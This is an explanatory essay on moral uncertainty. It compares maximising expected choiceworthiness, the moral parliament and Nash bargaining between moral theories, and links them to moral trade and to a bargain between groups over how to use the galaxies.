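# Moral parliaments and cosmic compromise: bargaining between moral theories and between groups with different values

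## Two bargaining problems: one inside a person, one between groups

A person who does not know which moral theory is true still has to act. One proposal in moral philosophy is to decide as though the theories were parties to a negotiation, each with its own standard of value. Real negotiations can also take place between people who disagree about what matters. If humanity ever spreads beyond the solar system, groups with different values may have to agree on what to do with billions of galaxies.

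The two problems look similar. In both, one decision has to take several standards of value into account, and something has to determine how much weight each standard gets. But the similarity may be superficial because a moral theory, unlike a group, owns nothing and cannot leave a negotiation. How far results about one kind of bargaining apply to the other depends on such differences.

### Moral uncertainty

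*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) begins with Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a pleasant restaurant meal or on four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Even if she knows all the relevant facts about the nets and the children, she may still not know whether she has to give the money away, because she does not know how strong her duties to distant strangers are. Learning more about malaria would not settle that. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is true, as distinct from uncertainty about empirical facts. Philosophers describe it with credences, which are degrees of belief in a theory, expressed as numbers from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Few people have such exact figures in mind, and the book's argument doesn't depend on the exact values.

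Some philosophers deny that there is a problem here. In one sense of "should", Alice should do what the true moral theory requires, whatever she believes, and a few writers hold that this is the only sense that applies to moral doubt. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, assume there is a second sense, which is relative to the person's credences. MacAskill and colleagues argue for this second sense with the case of a woman who wonders whether chickens are persons, and so whether she may eat them. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which traits make something a person. It would be odd if she had to find out which before she could know how cautious to be. Everyone agrees that she should be cautious if the doubt is empirical, so the burden of proof seems to fall on those who would treat moral doubt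 differently.

The simplest rule for acting under moral uncertainty is "my favourite theory": do what the theory with the highest credence recommends. The main rival is maximising expected choiceworthiness, or MEC. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option on a given theory, and MEC tells the person to choose the option with the highest credence-weighted average of it:

expected choiceworthiness of A = p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + …

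Here p₁ is the credence in the first theory and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A on that theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice has a credence of 0.7 in a permissive view, on which the meal is better than the nets by 1 unit, and 0.3 in a demanding view, on which the nets are better by 10. If she followed her favourite theory, she would go to the restaurant. Under MEC she buys the nets, because 0.3 × 10 = 3 is greater than 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. With these stakes, she would buy the nets under MEC whenever her credence in the demanding view was above one eleventh.

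Two common complaints against "my favourite theory" are that it ignores stakes and that its answer depends on how finely one divides the theories. To illustrate the second, MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with a credence of 0.4 in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten and 0.6 in utilitarianism, which permits it. Utilitarianism is her favourite theory. Then she learns that there are two slightly different versions of utilitarianism, and she gives each a credence of 0.3. Her favourite is now the theory that forbids the killing, so the verdict flips, even though she still has a credence of 0.6 that the killing is permissible.

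MEC avoids both problems but has two of its own. The first is that it needs intertheoretic comparisons, which state how much a gain according to one theory is worth relative to a gain according to another. The ten-to-one ratio in Alice's case was such a comparison, and it was assumed without justification. Each theory may supply a good scale for its own judgements without anything to connect the two scales. Sceptics conclude that the weighted average is often undefined. MacAskill and colleagues think that many comparisons are meaningful, and for those that are not, they propose a statistical method for putting the theories on one scale.

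The other complaint is fanaticism, where a theory with a tiny credence can determine the choice because the stakes on that theory are enormous. If Alice had a 1% credence that lying is infinitely wrong, a naive use of MEC would forbid her from telling a small lie to save ten lives.

In response to these complaints, some philosophers have turned to models of group decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that a morally uncertain person resembles a divided group, because the parts conflict but only the whole can act. In the best-known model, the moral parliament, each theory gets delegates in an imagined assembly in proportion to the person's credence in it. Bargaining theory, the part of economics about how parties divide the gains from cooperation, provides a more exact model, and it can use each moral theory's own scale without converting one into another.

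Another case from MacAskill and colleagues suggests why compromise can be attractive even when only one person is deciding. It concerns theories of what makes a life go well, but has the same structure as a choice between moral theories. Rebecca is split evenly between hedonism, on which a good life is a pleasant one, and a theory on which a good life is one of self-realisation. She can choose a decadent life with vast pleasure and little else, a secluded life of study with almost no pleasure, or a middle path with slightly less pleasure than the first and slightly less contemplation than the second. Neither theory ranks the middle path highest, so Rebecca would never choose it by picking one theory and following it. Yet it seems clearly the sensible choice. The bargaining model favours it because it is a good life on both theories, and MEC can also recommend it, given a suitable common scale.

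### Moral trade

People with different moral views can literally bargain with each other. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering of farmed animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty, but he eats meat because it is slightly more convenient and he does not think that animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty, and that either may end the arrangement at any time. Both think the deal makes the world better. Paul makes a small sacrifice, and several hundred dollars a year go to the poor in return. Victoria had been giving about $100 a year and would not have given 1 per cent for the sake of fighting poverty alone, but the deal roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering.

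Ord defines moral trade as trade that differences in the parties' moral views make possible. This excludes some exchanges that do good. Two charities that swap a car for a redesigned website may both think the swap makes the world better, but they trade because their needs differ, and could do so even if they agreed on every moral question. People with opposing views on an issue can make a moral trade. For example, a supporter and an opponent of gun control who each plan to give $1,000 to their own side's campaign can both give to Oxfam instead, provided each would rather see $2,000 go there than have the two donations cancel out.

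Such a trade is an improvement by the standards of the people who make it, but outsiders may disagree. It also requires two kinds of trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul is not eating meat, which she can partly check. Because the value of the deal depends on what would have happened without it, she also has to trust that he would not have given up meat anyway. That is much harder to check, and Paul himself may not know. Ord regards the need for this second kind of trust as a serious obstacle to getting the full gains from moral trade.

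There is a case halfway between the two problems. Alex wants to fly from Boston to Paris but cannot reconcile the flight with his concern about the climate. A friend suggests that he fly and pay to offset twice the carbon. Alex would enjoy this more than staying at home, and he thinks it would also be better for the climate. Ord calls this intrapersonal moral trade and leaves it outside his formal definition of moral trade, though he thinks some of his analysis applies to it. Alex is balancing self-interest against morality and is not in doubt about which moral theory is true. Still, one person can evidently hold two standards of value and find a trade between them.

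### A bargain over galaxies

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the long-term-future research organisation Forethought, describes a trade in which whole groups divide up galaxies. Suppose most people have fairly ordinary moral views, and a smaller group accepts total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total wellbeing. The majority turns the Milky Way into a utopia that fits its views. The utilitarians take every other galaxy humanity can reach and fill it with whatever produces the most wellbeing. Each group gets a future very close to the best possible by its own standards, and this might be true even if one group were far smaller than the other.

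*No Easy Eutopia*, a companion essay from Forethought, shows why the split works. Its "common-sense utopia" is a society of a hundred billion people at any one time, happy and free, with nature restored on Earth and very little suffering among animals or artificial minds. That society fits inside one galaxy with almost all of it to spare. The essay puts the number of galaxies humanity could affect at about 20 billion, so the utilitarians give up one part in 20 billion of what they might have had. A cosmic compromise is a bargain among groups with different values over how to use the resources of the reachable universe. When the groups want such different amounts, it can require very little sacrifice from anyone.

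Forethought thinks that some combination of partial moral agreement and trade is the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future. It defines this on a scale where human extinction has a value of 0 and a best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. A future worth more than 0.5 is mostly great, and one worth more than 0.9 is near-best. The claim about trade assumes that mostly-great futures are a narrow target, so that a rich, peaceful and free civilisation could still miss most of the value that was possible.

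Forethought thinks it unlikely that nearly everyone with power would come to the correct moral view and act on it, whatever the nature of morality turns out to be. If there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes, the correct view would probably strike most people as alien. They might learn it and not care, or prefer not to learn it. If there are no such facts, people who reflect from different starting points have little reason to reach the same view. Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best, or about what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. If the target is as narrow as assumed, that disagreement is enough to make each one's ideal future nearly worthless to the other.

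Humanity might also reach the best outcome while aiming for something else, as people pursuing their own wealth have made the world richer. That would be a large coincidence unless what people want for themselves closely matches what is best overall.

Trade requires less than either. Some minority has to hold the correct view and be willing to spend most of its resources on it, but nobody else has to change their mind. Forethought counts a minority as small as about one in a million people, weighted by power. Advanced technology would also remove some obstacles to deals like Victoria and Paul's, since superintelligent AI might make unbreakable contracts and find profitable exchanges that human negotiators would miss.

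Trade looks best partly because the alternatives look so poor. It also depends on demanding conditions. If only a few people hold power, the correct moral view may have no one to represent it. A majority may ban what a minority values most. Worst of all, parties who can bargain can also make threats, and on many moral views, carrying out even a few of them could wipe out most of the gains. William MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, had once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 per cent of what it might be. After working through the essay's arguments, he raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent, which is a large increase but still a small fraction of what the future might be worth.

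### Linear and satiable views

The Milky Way deal works because the two groups differ in how much they value additional resources. A view's attainable value is the most value, by its own standards, that could be achieved if all resources were used as the view recommends. On a linear view, value grows in proportion to resources without limit, so twice as many galaxies, equally well used, are twice as good. Total utilitarianism is the standard example. On a satiable view, a small share of resources is enough to achieve nearly all the attainable value.

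Let r be the share of all resources that a view controls, from 0 to 1. For a linear view, the fraction of attainable value achieved is r. For a satiable view it might be 1 − e^(−1000r), which rises steeply and then flattens. With 1 per cent of resources, the linear view achieves 1 per cent of its attainable value, while the satiable view achieves more than 99.99 per cent. The constant 1000 is arbitrary, and a view that needed only one galaxy out of 20 billion would have a far steeper curve.

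Linear views need not be moral ones. Someone might want two thousand blissful copies of himself twice as much as one thousand, or want to collect galaxies, and Forethought stresses that such preferences could take as many resources to satisfy as any moral theory.

A view is satiable only if value levels off within the range of resources that the parties are bargaining over. An upper limit on value doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that, on some view, the value of the whole universe can never exceed some maximum. If the universe is vast and full of other civilisations, then, as Forethought argues in the companion essay, everything humanity does covers only a tiny part of the value curve, and a tiny part of a smooth curve is almost a straight line. People with such a view would behave in practice like people with a linear one.

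A party that values resources linearly poses a problem for both kinds of bargaining. Its demand for resources never runs out, and a small share of resources gives it only a small share of what it values. It may therefore end up with nearly everything despite having a small weight, as the utilitarians do in the Milky Way deal, or it may get only a small share and lose almost all the value it could have attained.

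### The vocabulary of bargaining

Economists use a diagram to represent a bargain between two parties, and Ord uses the same diagram for moral trade. The horizontal axis measures how good an outcome is on the first party's view, and the vertical axis how good it is on the second's. Each outcome the parties could bring about, separately or together, is a point on the diagram. The axes don't need to share a unit. Doubling one party's scale stretches the diagram, but doesn't change whether one outcome is better than another for both parties.

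A point is wasteful if another feasible point is better for one party and no worse for the other. The remaining points form the Pareto frontier, the upper right-hand edge of the feasible set. Lotteries can add points to the feasible set. In Ord's example, two people could achieve much more by working together on one of their projects for an afternoon, but each would slightly prefer working alone to helping with the other's project. Neither project is acceptable to both, but a coin toss to decide between them may well be.

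The disagreement point is what each party gets if there is no agreement. In a free negotiation neither side will accept less than that, so only points above and to the right of it are possible agreements. It also affects bargaining power, since a party that would do nearly as well without a deal has less to lose by holding out.

We can plot the Milky Way example on the diagram with invented figures, scaling both axes so that 1 is all the value a group could attain. Without a deal, the majority gets nine tenths of every galaxy and the utilitarians get one tenth. We assume that the majority dislikes sharing its home galaxy and so gets a value of only 0.9. The utilitarians value resources linearly, so they get 0.1. The disagreement point is (0.9, 0.1), and the deal moves both groups to a point just short of (1, 1). Hardly any conflict is left there, but the majority gains only about 0.1 while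 the utilitarians gain about 0.9.

If the majority is replaced by a second linear group that wants something quite different done with the galaxies, the frontier becomes a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). A nine-to-one division of resources already lies on that line at (0.9, 0.1), so no trade can help both groups. The exception is a hybrid good, a single use of resources that is highly valuable on several views, such as a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. Forethought thinks that good hybrids between linear views are possible but unlikely, because the best use of resources on each such view is probably very specific.

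When the parties prefer different points on the frontier, a bargaining solution selects one. Nash's solution maximises a weighted product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, where the weights set how much each party counts. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, the parties are moral theories and the weights are credences, so a higher credence in one theory moves the chosen point along the frontier in that theory's favour. Between groups, the weights would come from power or resources.

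The disagreement point is harder to carry over to moral theories. If Victoria and Paul fail to agree, she goes on giving $100 and he goes on eating meat. Ord remarks in a footnote that the analyses of moral trade and moral uncertainty run parallel up to this point, but that moral uncertainty has no analogue of the default. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concede that talk of theories bargaining is "only metaphorical", with no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. They propose choosing a disagreement point that makes the resulting advice sensible. That may be workable, but it requires the philosopher to supply a default that real negotiators would already have.

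The table matches parts of one problem with parts of the other. Its third row uses the parliamentary picture, which the journal version of the same paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), credits to Nick Bostrom and others. These matches are a hypothesis to be tested, and the one in the row on disagreement already looks somewhat doubtful.

| Part of the bargain | Inside one person | Between groups |
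|---|---|---|
| Party | A moral theory | A group with shared values |
| Bargaining weight | Credence in the theory | Power or resources |
| Representative | Delegate in an imagined parliament | Negotiator |
| Feasible outcomes | The options open to the person | Possible uses of the reachable universe |
| Measure of success | Choiceworthiness on the theory | Value by the group's own lights |
| Disagreement point | No obvious fact; the model has to supply one | Whatever would happen without a deal |

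## The moral parliament: delegates, negotiation and voting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the moral parliament in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. Bostrom's blog post *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009) introduces it with a case where a weighted average is hard to apply. Someone is unsure whether total or average happiness matters. An action would add 5 units to the total and take 2 from the average, perhaps by creating a person who is happy but less happy than everyone else. Even if the person deciding has exact credences in the two views, it is unclear how to turn them into a decision, and including theories about duties or virtues makes this harder.

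Bostrom's answer was the parliament, in which the theories' delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote. The person does what the parliament decides. Suppose someone has 10 per cent credence in total utilitarianism and 90 per cent in egoism. The egoist delegates win most votes, but the utilitarians can give up their influence on everyday matters to get their way on the few issues they think most important. The person might donate part of their income to research on threats to humanity's survival, and otherwise live selfishly.

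Bostrom called this a kind of metaphor and admitted that it left a lot open. Ten years later, in *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, forum user richard_ngo (2019) reported finding no paper that developed the idea in detail. Replies pointed to Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's closely related bargaining model. Newberry and Ord (2021) gave the parliament itself its first formal treatment in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

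In their version, each percentage point of credence is worth one delegate, and a larger parliament can represent fractions of a point. It makes no difference whether 90 utilitarian delegates belong to one party or to ten slightly different ones, as long as they agree about the decision at hand. This avoids a problem with "my favourite theory", whose verdict can depend on how theories are divided up.

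Next, the delegates negotiate. They can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. In a comment reproduced in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a LessWrong forum discussion, Bostrom said that he wanted to rule out blackmail but had not fully specified what that meant. He also had no rule for setting the agenda. Newberry and Ord leave the agenda largely to common sense, and would convene the parliament when the moral stakes are significant and the options fairly clear.

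Finally, each delegate votes for one option. Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. An option with 30 of 100 votes has a 30 per cent chance.

### Why a lottery makes majorities bargain

Suppose 60 delegates represent theory X and 40 represent theory Y. On X, option A is worth 10 and option B is worth 0, and on Y these values are reversed. A compromise, C, is worth 8 on each theory's own scale.

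If the option with the most votes wins, X's delegates use their majority to choose A and have no reason to discuss C. Under proportional chances voting, they have a 60 per cent chance of getting A and a 40 per cent chance of getting the outcome they like least. Without a deal, X's delegates can therefore expect 6 and Y's can expect 4, so both sides do better by agreeing on C.

The size of the concession depends on the size of the minority. With 95 delegates, X's side could expect a value of 9.5 without a deal, so it would agree to a unanimous vote for C only if C were worth more than that.

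The agreement also has to be binding. If Y's delegates vote for C as promised while X's delegates break their word and vote for A, X's side can expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, which is better than the 8 it would get by keeping the deal. Y's side has a similar incentive to break it. In an imagined parliament, one can stipulate that delegates keep their promises.

In a lottery, an option that almost every delegate opposes will sometimes win. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord adopt a trick from Bostrom's post. The delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, but in fact the option with the most votes always wins. Real members of parliament would eventually discover this, but because the delegates are imaginary, the model can assume they never do.

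The trick protects a minority only when there is something to negotiate about. One participant in the LessWrong discussion imagined a single decision between options A and B. On one theory, A is vastly worse than B. On the other, which is slightly more probable, A is a little better. The delegates have no compromise to propose and no other vote to trade, so A wins. A real lottery would have given B nearly an even chance. Other participants suggested adding dummy motions for the delegates to trade over, or having them negotiate before they know which decisions they will face.

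### Kira's Dinner

Newberry and Ord use a restaurant order to compare the methods. Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four views. Human Welfare is a utilitarian view that counts only human welfare. Vertebrate Welfare also counts pigs but treats the welfare of clams as negligible, and Animal Welfare counts humans, pigs and clams. No Pork is a rule that forbids eating pork. The three utilitarian views permit only the best option, so they forbid even a harmless dinner if another would be slightly better.

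| Dinner | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) | Credence that it is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Yes | No | No | No | 40% |
| Linguine with clams | No | Yes | No | Yes | 50% |
| Lentil curry | No | No | Yes | Yes | 30% |

If Kira follows her favourite theory, she orders the pork pie. Under a related rule, "my favourite option", she orders the dish most likely to be permissible, which is the linguine. Neither rule depends on how much is at stake on each view.

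MEC probably favours the curry, though the case does not include the numbers needed to be sure. Pork is easy to rule out because it is a serious wrong on three of the views. The choice between curry and linguine is closer. Human Welfare and Vertebrate Welfare together have 70 per cent of the credence, and both slightly favour the linguine because Kira would enjoy it more. Animal Welfare favours the curry but has only 10 per cent. If the first two views favour the linguine by the same margin, MEC selects the curry only if Animal Welfare favours it by more than seven times that margin. That is plausible if clams matter morally, but comparing the margins requires a common scale across the views.

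Newberry and Ord think the parliament would also settle on the curry. Sixty delegates strongly oppose the pork pie and ten strongly oppose the linguine, but nobody strongly opposes the curry.

This is less certain than it sounds if dinner is the only motion. Curry is the worst of the three options according to Human Welfare, so that theory's 40 delegates would do better to refuse a deal and take their chances in the lottery. Their objection is mild only compared with other theories' objections, or with what they could win on other motions. If the parliament were also voting on other motions, they might give up the pork pie in return for votes on something more important to them.

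The lottery trick creates another difficulty. The 20 No Pork delegates are indifferent between the linguine and the curry. If they all vote for the curry and there are no deals, the count is 40 for pork pie, 30 for linguine and 30 for curry. Pork pie wins, although 60 delegates think it is wrong. Ordinary voters would unite behind one of the alternatives to prevent this, but delegates who believe in the lottery have no reason to, because the pork pie's chance is 40 per cent however its opponents divide their votes. Participants in the LessWrong discussion proposed replacing the final count with approval voting, in which delegates can support several options, or with a series of eliminations, either of which might solve this problem.

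### Middle options

Newberry and Ord's most interesting argument against MEC is that it rarely selects a compromise. They imagine two options, each excellent on one theory and barely acceptable on the other. Many people would prefer a third option that is fairly good on both.

For example, suppose C is worth 6 on both theory X and theory Y, instead of 8. Let w be the weight MEC gives to X after accounting for credences and the exchange rate between the theories. Option A then scores 10w, option B scores 10(1 − w), and C always scores 6, so C comes first only if w is between 0.4 and 0.6. If C is worth 4 on each theory, it never comes first, because A or B always scores at least 5. On a diagram with one theory on each axis, A and B lie at the ends of a straight line. MEC cannot select an option below that line, and it selects one just above it only for a narrow range of weights.

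The parliament does better with options above the line. Suppose X has 70 delegates, Y has 30, and C is worth 6 to each. Without a deal, X can expect 7 and Y can expect 3. If they agree to cast 40 ballots for A and 60 for C, those figures rise to 7.6 and 3.6. C then has the most votes and wins, whereas MEC with w = 0.7 would have selected A.

Newberry and Ord suggest that some versions of the parliament could select options below the line, but it is hard to see how their preferred version would do so in a single decision like this one. The outcome the two sides can expect without a deal always lies on the line, so any option below the line is worse for at least one of them. If C is worth 4 to each side, delegates who care only about expected value would choose a coin toss between A and B, which gives each side an expected 5. One can still prefer C because it avoids a decision that is terrible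 on one theory, but that is a reason to dislike moral gambles, and a defender of MEC may reply that the numbers should already reflect how terrible the outcome is.

### Cyclic majorities

The main theoretical objection to the parliament comes from a voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Suppose three theories each have a third of the delegates and rank three options as follows.

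| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

In a choice between A and B alone, theories 1 and 3 favour A, so A wins by two to one. B beats C by the same margin, and C beats A, so the parliament's judgements are intransitive. With only two options in each vote and nothing else to trade, negotiation cannot help.

A person who makes decisions one at a time in this way can end up with a series of choices that is worse, on every theory, than another available series. Delegates may fight over an early decision that hardly matters to them instead of conceding it in return for a later one that does. Negotiating all the decisions together would remove the problem, but would be impossibly complicated.

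Newberry and Ord accept that intransitivity is a major defect, and say that problems like it push people towards MEC. They also think that avoiding fanaticism almost requires it. The parliament avoids fanaticism because a theory gets no extra delegates for implying that the stakes are enormous. For the same reason, the parliament cannot detect when a decision matters much more on one theory than on another. Newberry and Ord cite a result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead about empirical uncertainty, according to which every approach is too reckless, too timid or intransitive. A reckless approach, which corresponds to a fanatical one, accepts almost any risk for a tiny chance of a large enough prize. A timid approach turns down enormous gains to avoid slightly worse odds. Someone who rejects fanaticism could therefore accept timidity instead of intransitivity, and Newberry and Ord suggest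 that timid approaches to moral uncertainty may be worth exploring.

A different voting rule would not remove every defect. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which applies voting between moral theories to machine learning, cites Arrow's impossibility theorem. The theorem covers non-random rules that combine voters' rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences, and its ranking of two options never depends on what voters think of a third, then one voter must dictate every result. The paper also finds serious problems with random voting.

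### How much the voting rule matters

Newberry and Ord point out that the rivals to their proposal can be seen as parliaments with different rules. "My favourite theory" gives the largest party absolute power. "My favourite option" is approval voting without deals or tactical votes. MEC is range voting, in which delegates score every option and the option with the highest total wins.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built software that makes it possible to check. In its *Moral Parliament Tool*, users fill a parliament with moral outlooks and choose a rule, and the software divides a budget among hypothetical charitable projects. One test used a parliament modelled on a 2019 survey of effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. About two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of some kind. The nine projects in the test covered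 global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks.

The same delegates produced very different budgets under different decision methods. "My favourite theory" favoured work on catastrophic risks. MEC split the money between shrimp welfare and AI risk, where the stakes are very large on some of the outlooks. Ranked-choice voting, which eliminates the weakest option in each round, favoured shrimp. Approval voting spread the money more widely, and two methods that give each outlook its own share of the money produced the most even budgets. The results also depended on factual assumptions. In a separate test with all the outlooks equally represented, a tenfold increase in the assumed impact of a campaign about existential threats made the campaign a favourite under MEC but not under approval voting.

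Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues describe a version for public health in *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, and it gives similar results. Six outlooks with equal representation divided a COVID-19 grant among five projects. Under MEC, all the money went to research on a new vaccine because two outlooks favoured it so strongly. Approval voting split the grant between that research and a campaign to promote existing vaccines, although only half the delegates approved of the winning budget. A rule that maximises the satisfaction of the least satisfied outlook produced a nearly even division.

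When Clatterbuck and colleagues added delegates who liked vaccine research, nearly every method shifted towards it. The methods that gave each outlook part of the budget changed less, since the minorities still had their own money to spend. None of the eight rules in this version is proportional chances voting, so the tests cannot show how well Newberry and Ord's proposal would work. They do suggest that a moral parliament's decisions depend largely on which rule it uses.

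### Votes between groups

If groups with different values ever vote on how to use the galaxies, the voting rule could decide whether a minority gets anything it values. Forethought's worry about majority bans applies even to the Milky Way deal. A simple ballot doesn't measure how much each side cares, so if 51 per cent of voters find the utilitarians' happy minds slightly distasteful, they can ban those minds everywhere, and the utilitarians lose nearly all the value they could have attained.

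Giving the minority its fair share of seats does not fix this. Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024) argue in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* that a faction with 49 per cent of the seats may still have no influence if the assembly decides by majority.

A majority might also shut the minority out permanently. One participant in the LessWrong discussion described an AI whose values come from a vote among several value systems and which is about to build a more powerful successor. A majority could vote for a successor that represents only its own members. Workshops on the problem had found no voting rule that reliably prevented this. The same could happen between groups if an early vote determined who took part in later ones.

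Voters can be treated as equals without majority rule. Saunders (2010) makes this point in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* using lottery voting, in which one randomly chosen ballot decides the outcome. If the utilitarians have 10 per cent of the votes and the winner of such a lottery controls every galaxy, the majority has a 10 per cent chance of losing even the Milky Way. That risk gives it a strong reason to agree to the split.

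The lottery is much less attractive when there is no good compromise. If two groups each want all the galaxies for incompatible purposes, a single draw may give everything to the smaller one. A group with abhorrent aims and 1 per cent of the votes would have a 1 per cent chance of getting its way everywhere. Luck tends to even out over many small decisions, and Heitzig and colleagues recommend considering voting methods with an element of chance for decisions that are frequent and not momentous. A permanent division of the universe would be a single, momentous decision.

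Newberry and Ord's way of avoiding a bad draw would not work here either. Real negotiators would find out that the option with the most votes always wins, and a majority that knew this could wait for the vote instead of compromising. The threat of a lottery would therefore work on them only if the lottery were real. Heitzig and colleagues describe the same problem in groups that seek consensus but fall back on majority rule if they fail.

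Real voters also need to be able to rely on each other's promises. In a plain lottery, a voter who switches to a compromise lowers their favourite option's chance of winning and gets nothing in return unless others switch too. Heitzig and colleagues propose a method that lets voters make their support for a compromise conditional on enough support from others. If too few join, the votes go back to the voters' favourites. This gives real voters an assurance that Newberry and Ord can simply stipulate for their imagined delegates, but it can't be stipulated that real parties are honest about what they want.

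The harder problem may be getting a majority to accept such a rule. In an online experiment that Heitzig and colleagues ran with real money, a sizable share of participants preferred a method with an element of chance to ordinary plurality voting, but those in the majority strongly preferred majority rule.

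## Nash bargaining between moral theories

In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, moral theories bargain without the parliament's vote, and a formula from economics, the Nash bargaining solution, determines what they agree on. This makes the model's advice exact enough to calculate and its defects easier to find.

### The formula

The players are the moral theories in which the person has some credence. Each theory i has a value function uᵢ, which assigns every option a number for its choiceworthiness. When the facts are uncertain, the theory ranks gambles by their expected value. This excludes theories that treat risk differently, such as one that ranks gambles only by their worst possible outcome, but MEC has the same limitation. The person may also choose a lottery between options.

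The model needs a disagreement value dᵢ for each theory as well. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several, and the calculations below use the lowest value that any available option has on the theory. The asymmetric Nash solution is the option that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

where no theory may end up below its disagreement value. Each bracket is a theory's gain from the agreement, and the exponents are the person's credences.

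The mathematician John Nash proposed the version without exponents in 1950. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list the four conditions from which he derived it. Rescaling one party's utilities must not change the outcome. No other feasible outcome may be better for one party and no worse for the rest. Parties in identical positions must do equally well. Removing an option that would not have been chosen must not change the outcome. Only maximizing Nash's product satisfies all four. Because a theory with a credence of 0.9 should count for more than one with 0.1, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add the exponents and give up the third condition.

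Taking logarithms does not change which option comes first, so the rule is equivalent to maximising

p₁ log(u₁ − d₁) + p₂ log(u₂ − d₂) + …

This looks like MEC, except that it averages the logarithms of the gains instead of the values themselves. Because a logarithm rises more and more slowly, an improvement of a given size counts for more on a theory that has gained little so far. Increasing a gain from 1 to 2 adds as much to the sum as increasing it from 10 to 20. Kaczmarek and colleagues give an example with two equally weighted parties. An agreement under which each gains 4 has a product of 16, while one under which they gain 2 and 6 has a product of 12, although the gains add up to 8 both times. If an option leaves any theory with no gain, its product is zero, and it ranks below every option in which all of them gain.

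Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe this as moral risk aversion. The person accepts a lower average to get an option that is reasonably good whichever theory is true.

### A good middle option

Suppose option A is worth 1 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2, option B is worth 0.7 on both, and option C is worth 0 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2. The disagreement value is 0 on each theory. A and C each have a Nash product of 0, and B has a Nash product of 0.7 whatever the credences are.

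B's only serious competitors are lotteries. If we start from B and move a small probability ε to A, the value on theory 1 rises by 0.3ε and the value on theory 2 falls by 0.7ε. Since both values start at 0.7, the sum of logarithms changes by about

ε × (0.3p₁ − 0.7p₂) / 0.7

Since p₂ = 1 − p₁, this is negative whenever p₁ is below 0.7. The same calculation for C shows that B beats any lottery with C when p₁ is above 0.3. The Nash solution is therefore B for any credence in theory 1 between 0.3 and 0.7. With a credence of 0.8 in theory 1, the solution is a lottery with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of B.

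This is a sensible result, but it gives little reason to prefer bargaining to MEC. If a unit of value counts the same on both theories, A scores p₁ under MEC, C scores 1 − p₁ and B scores 0.7, so MEC selects B over exactly the same range. The rules differ only outside that range, where MEC selects A or C outright. They differ more if B is worth more on one theory than on the other. If B were worth 0.9 on theory 1 and 0.5 on theory 2, the Nash solution would be B for credences in theory 1 from 0.5 to 0.9, while MEC would select B from about 0.36 to 0.83.

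Nash bargaining generally resembles MEC because any Nash solution also maximises a weighted sum of the theories' values, where the weight on each theory is its credence divided by its gain at the solution. In effect, Nash bargaining is a form of MEC in which the bargain sets the exchange rate, and a unit of value counts for less on a theory that gains more. The online essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison* therefore classes it as a "collective" normalisation, since it puts all the theories on one scale together rather than rescaling each separately. At B both theories gain 0.7, so the exchange rate is one to one and the rules agree.

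### Splitting a fund

The difference is much clearer when someone divides a sum of money. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine that James has a fixed charitable budget to divide between work on poverty and work on animal welfare. On theory 1, animal suffering counts for little, so the money does far more good if it goes to poverty. On theory 2, animal suffering counts for much more, and the money does far more good if it goes to animal welfare. On both theories, the value of funding each cause is proportional to the money spent on it.

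Let λ be the share that goes to poverty. We can set the worst allocation on each theory at 0 and the best at 1, so that u₁ = λ and u₂ = 1 − λ. With a credence of p in theory 1, James has to maximise

p log λ + (1 − p) log(1 − λ)

At the maximum, the slope is zero:

p/λ − (1 − p)/(1 − λ) = 0, so λ = p

The money is split in proportion to the credences. If James has a credence of 0.7 in theory 1, then 70 per cent of the money goes to poverty and 30 per cent to animals. With more theories, each favouring a different cause, every cause receives a share equal to the credence in its theory.

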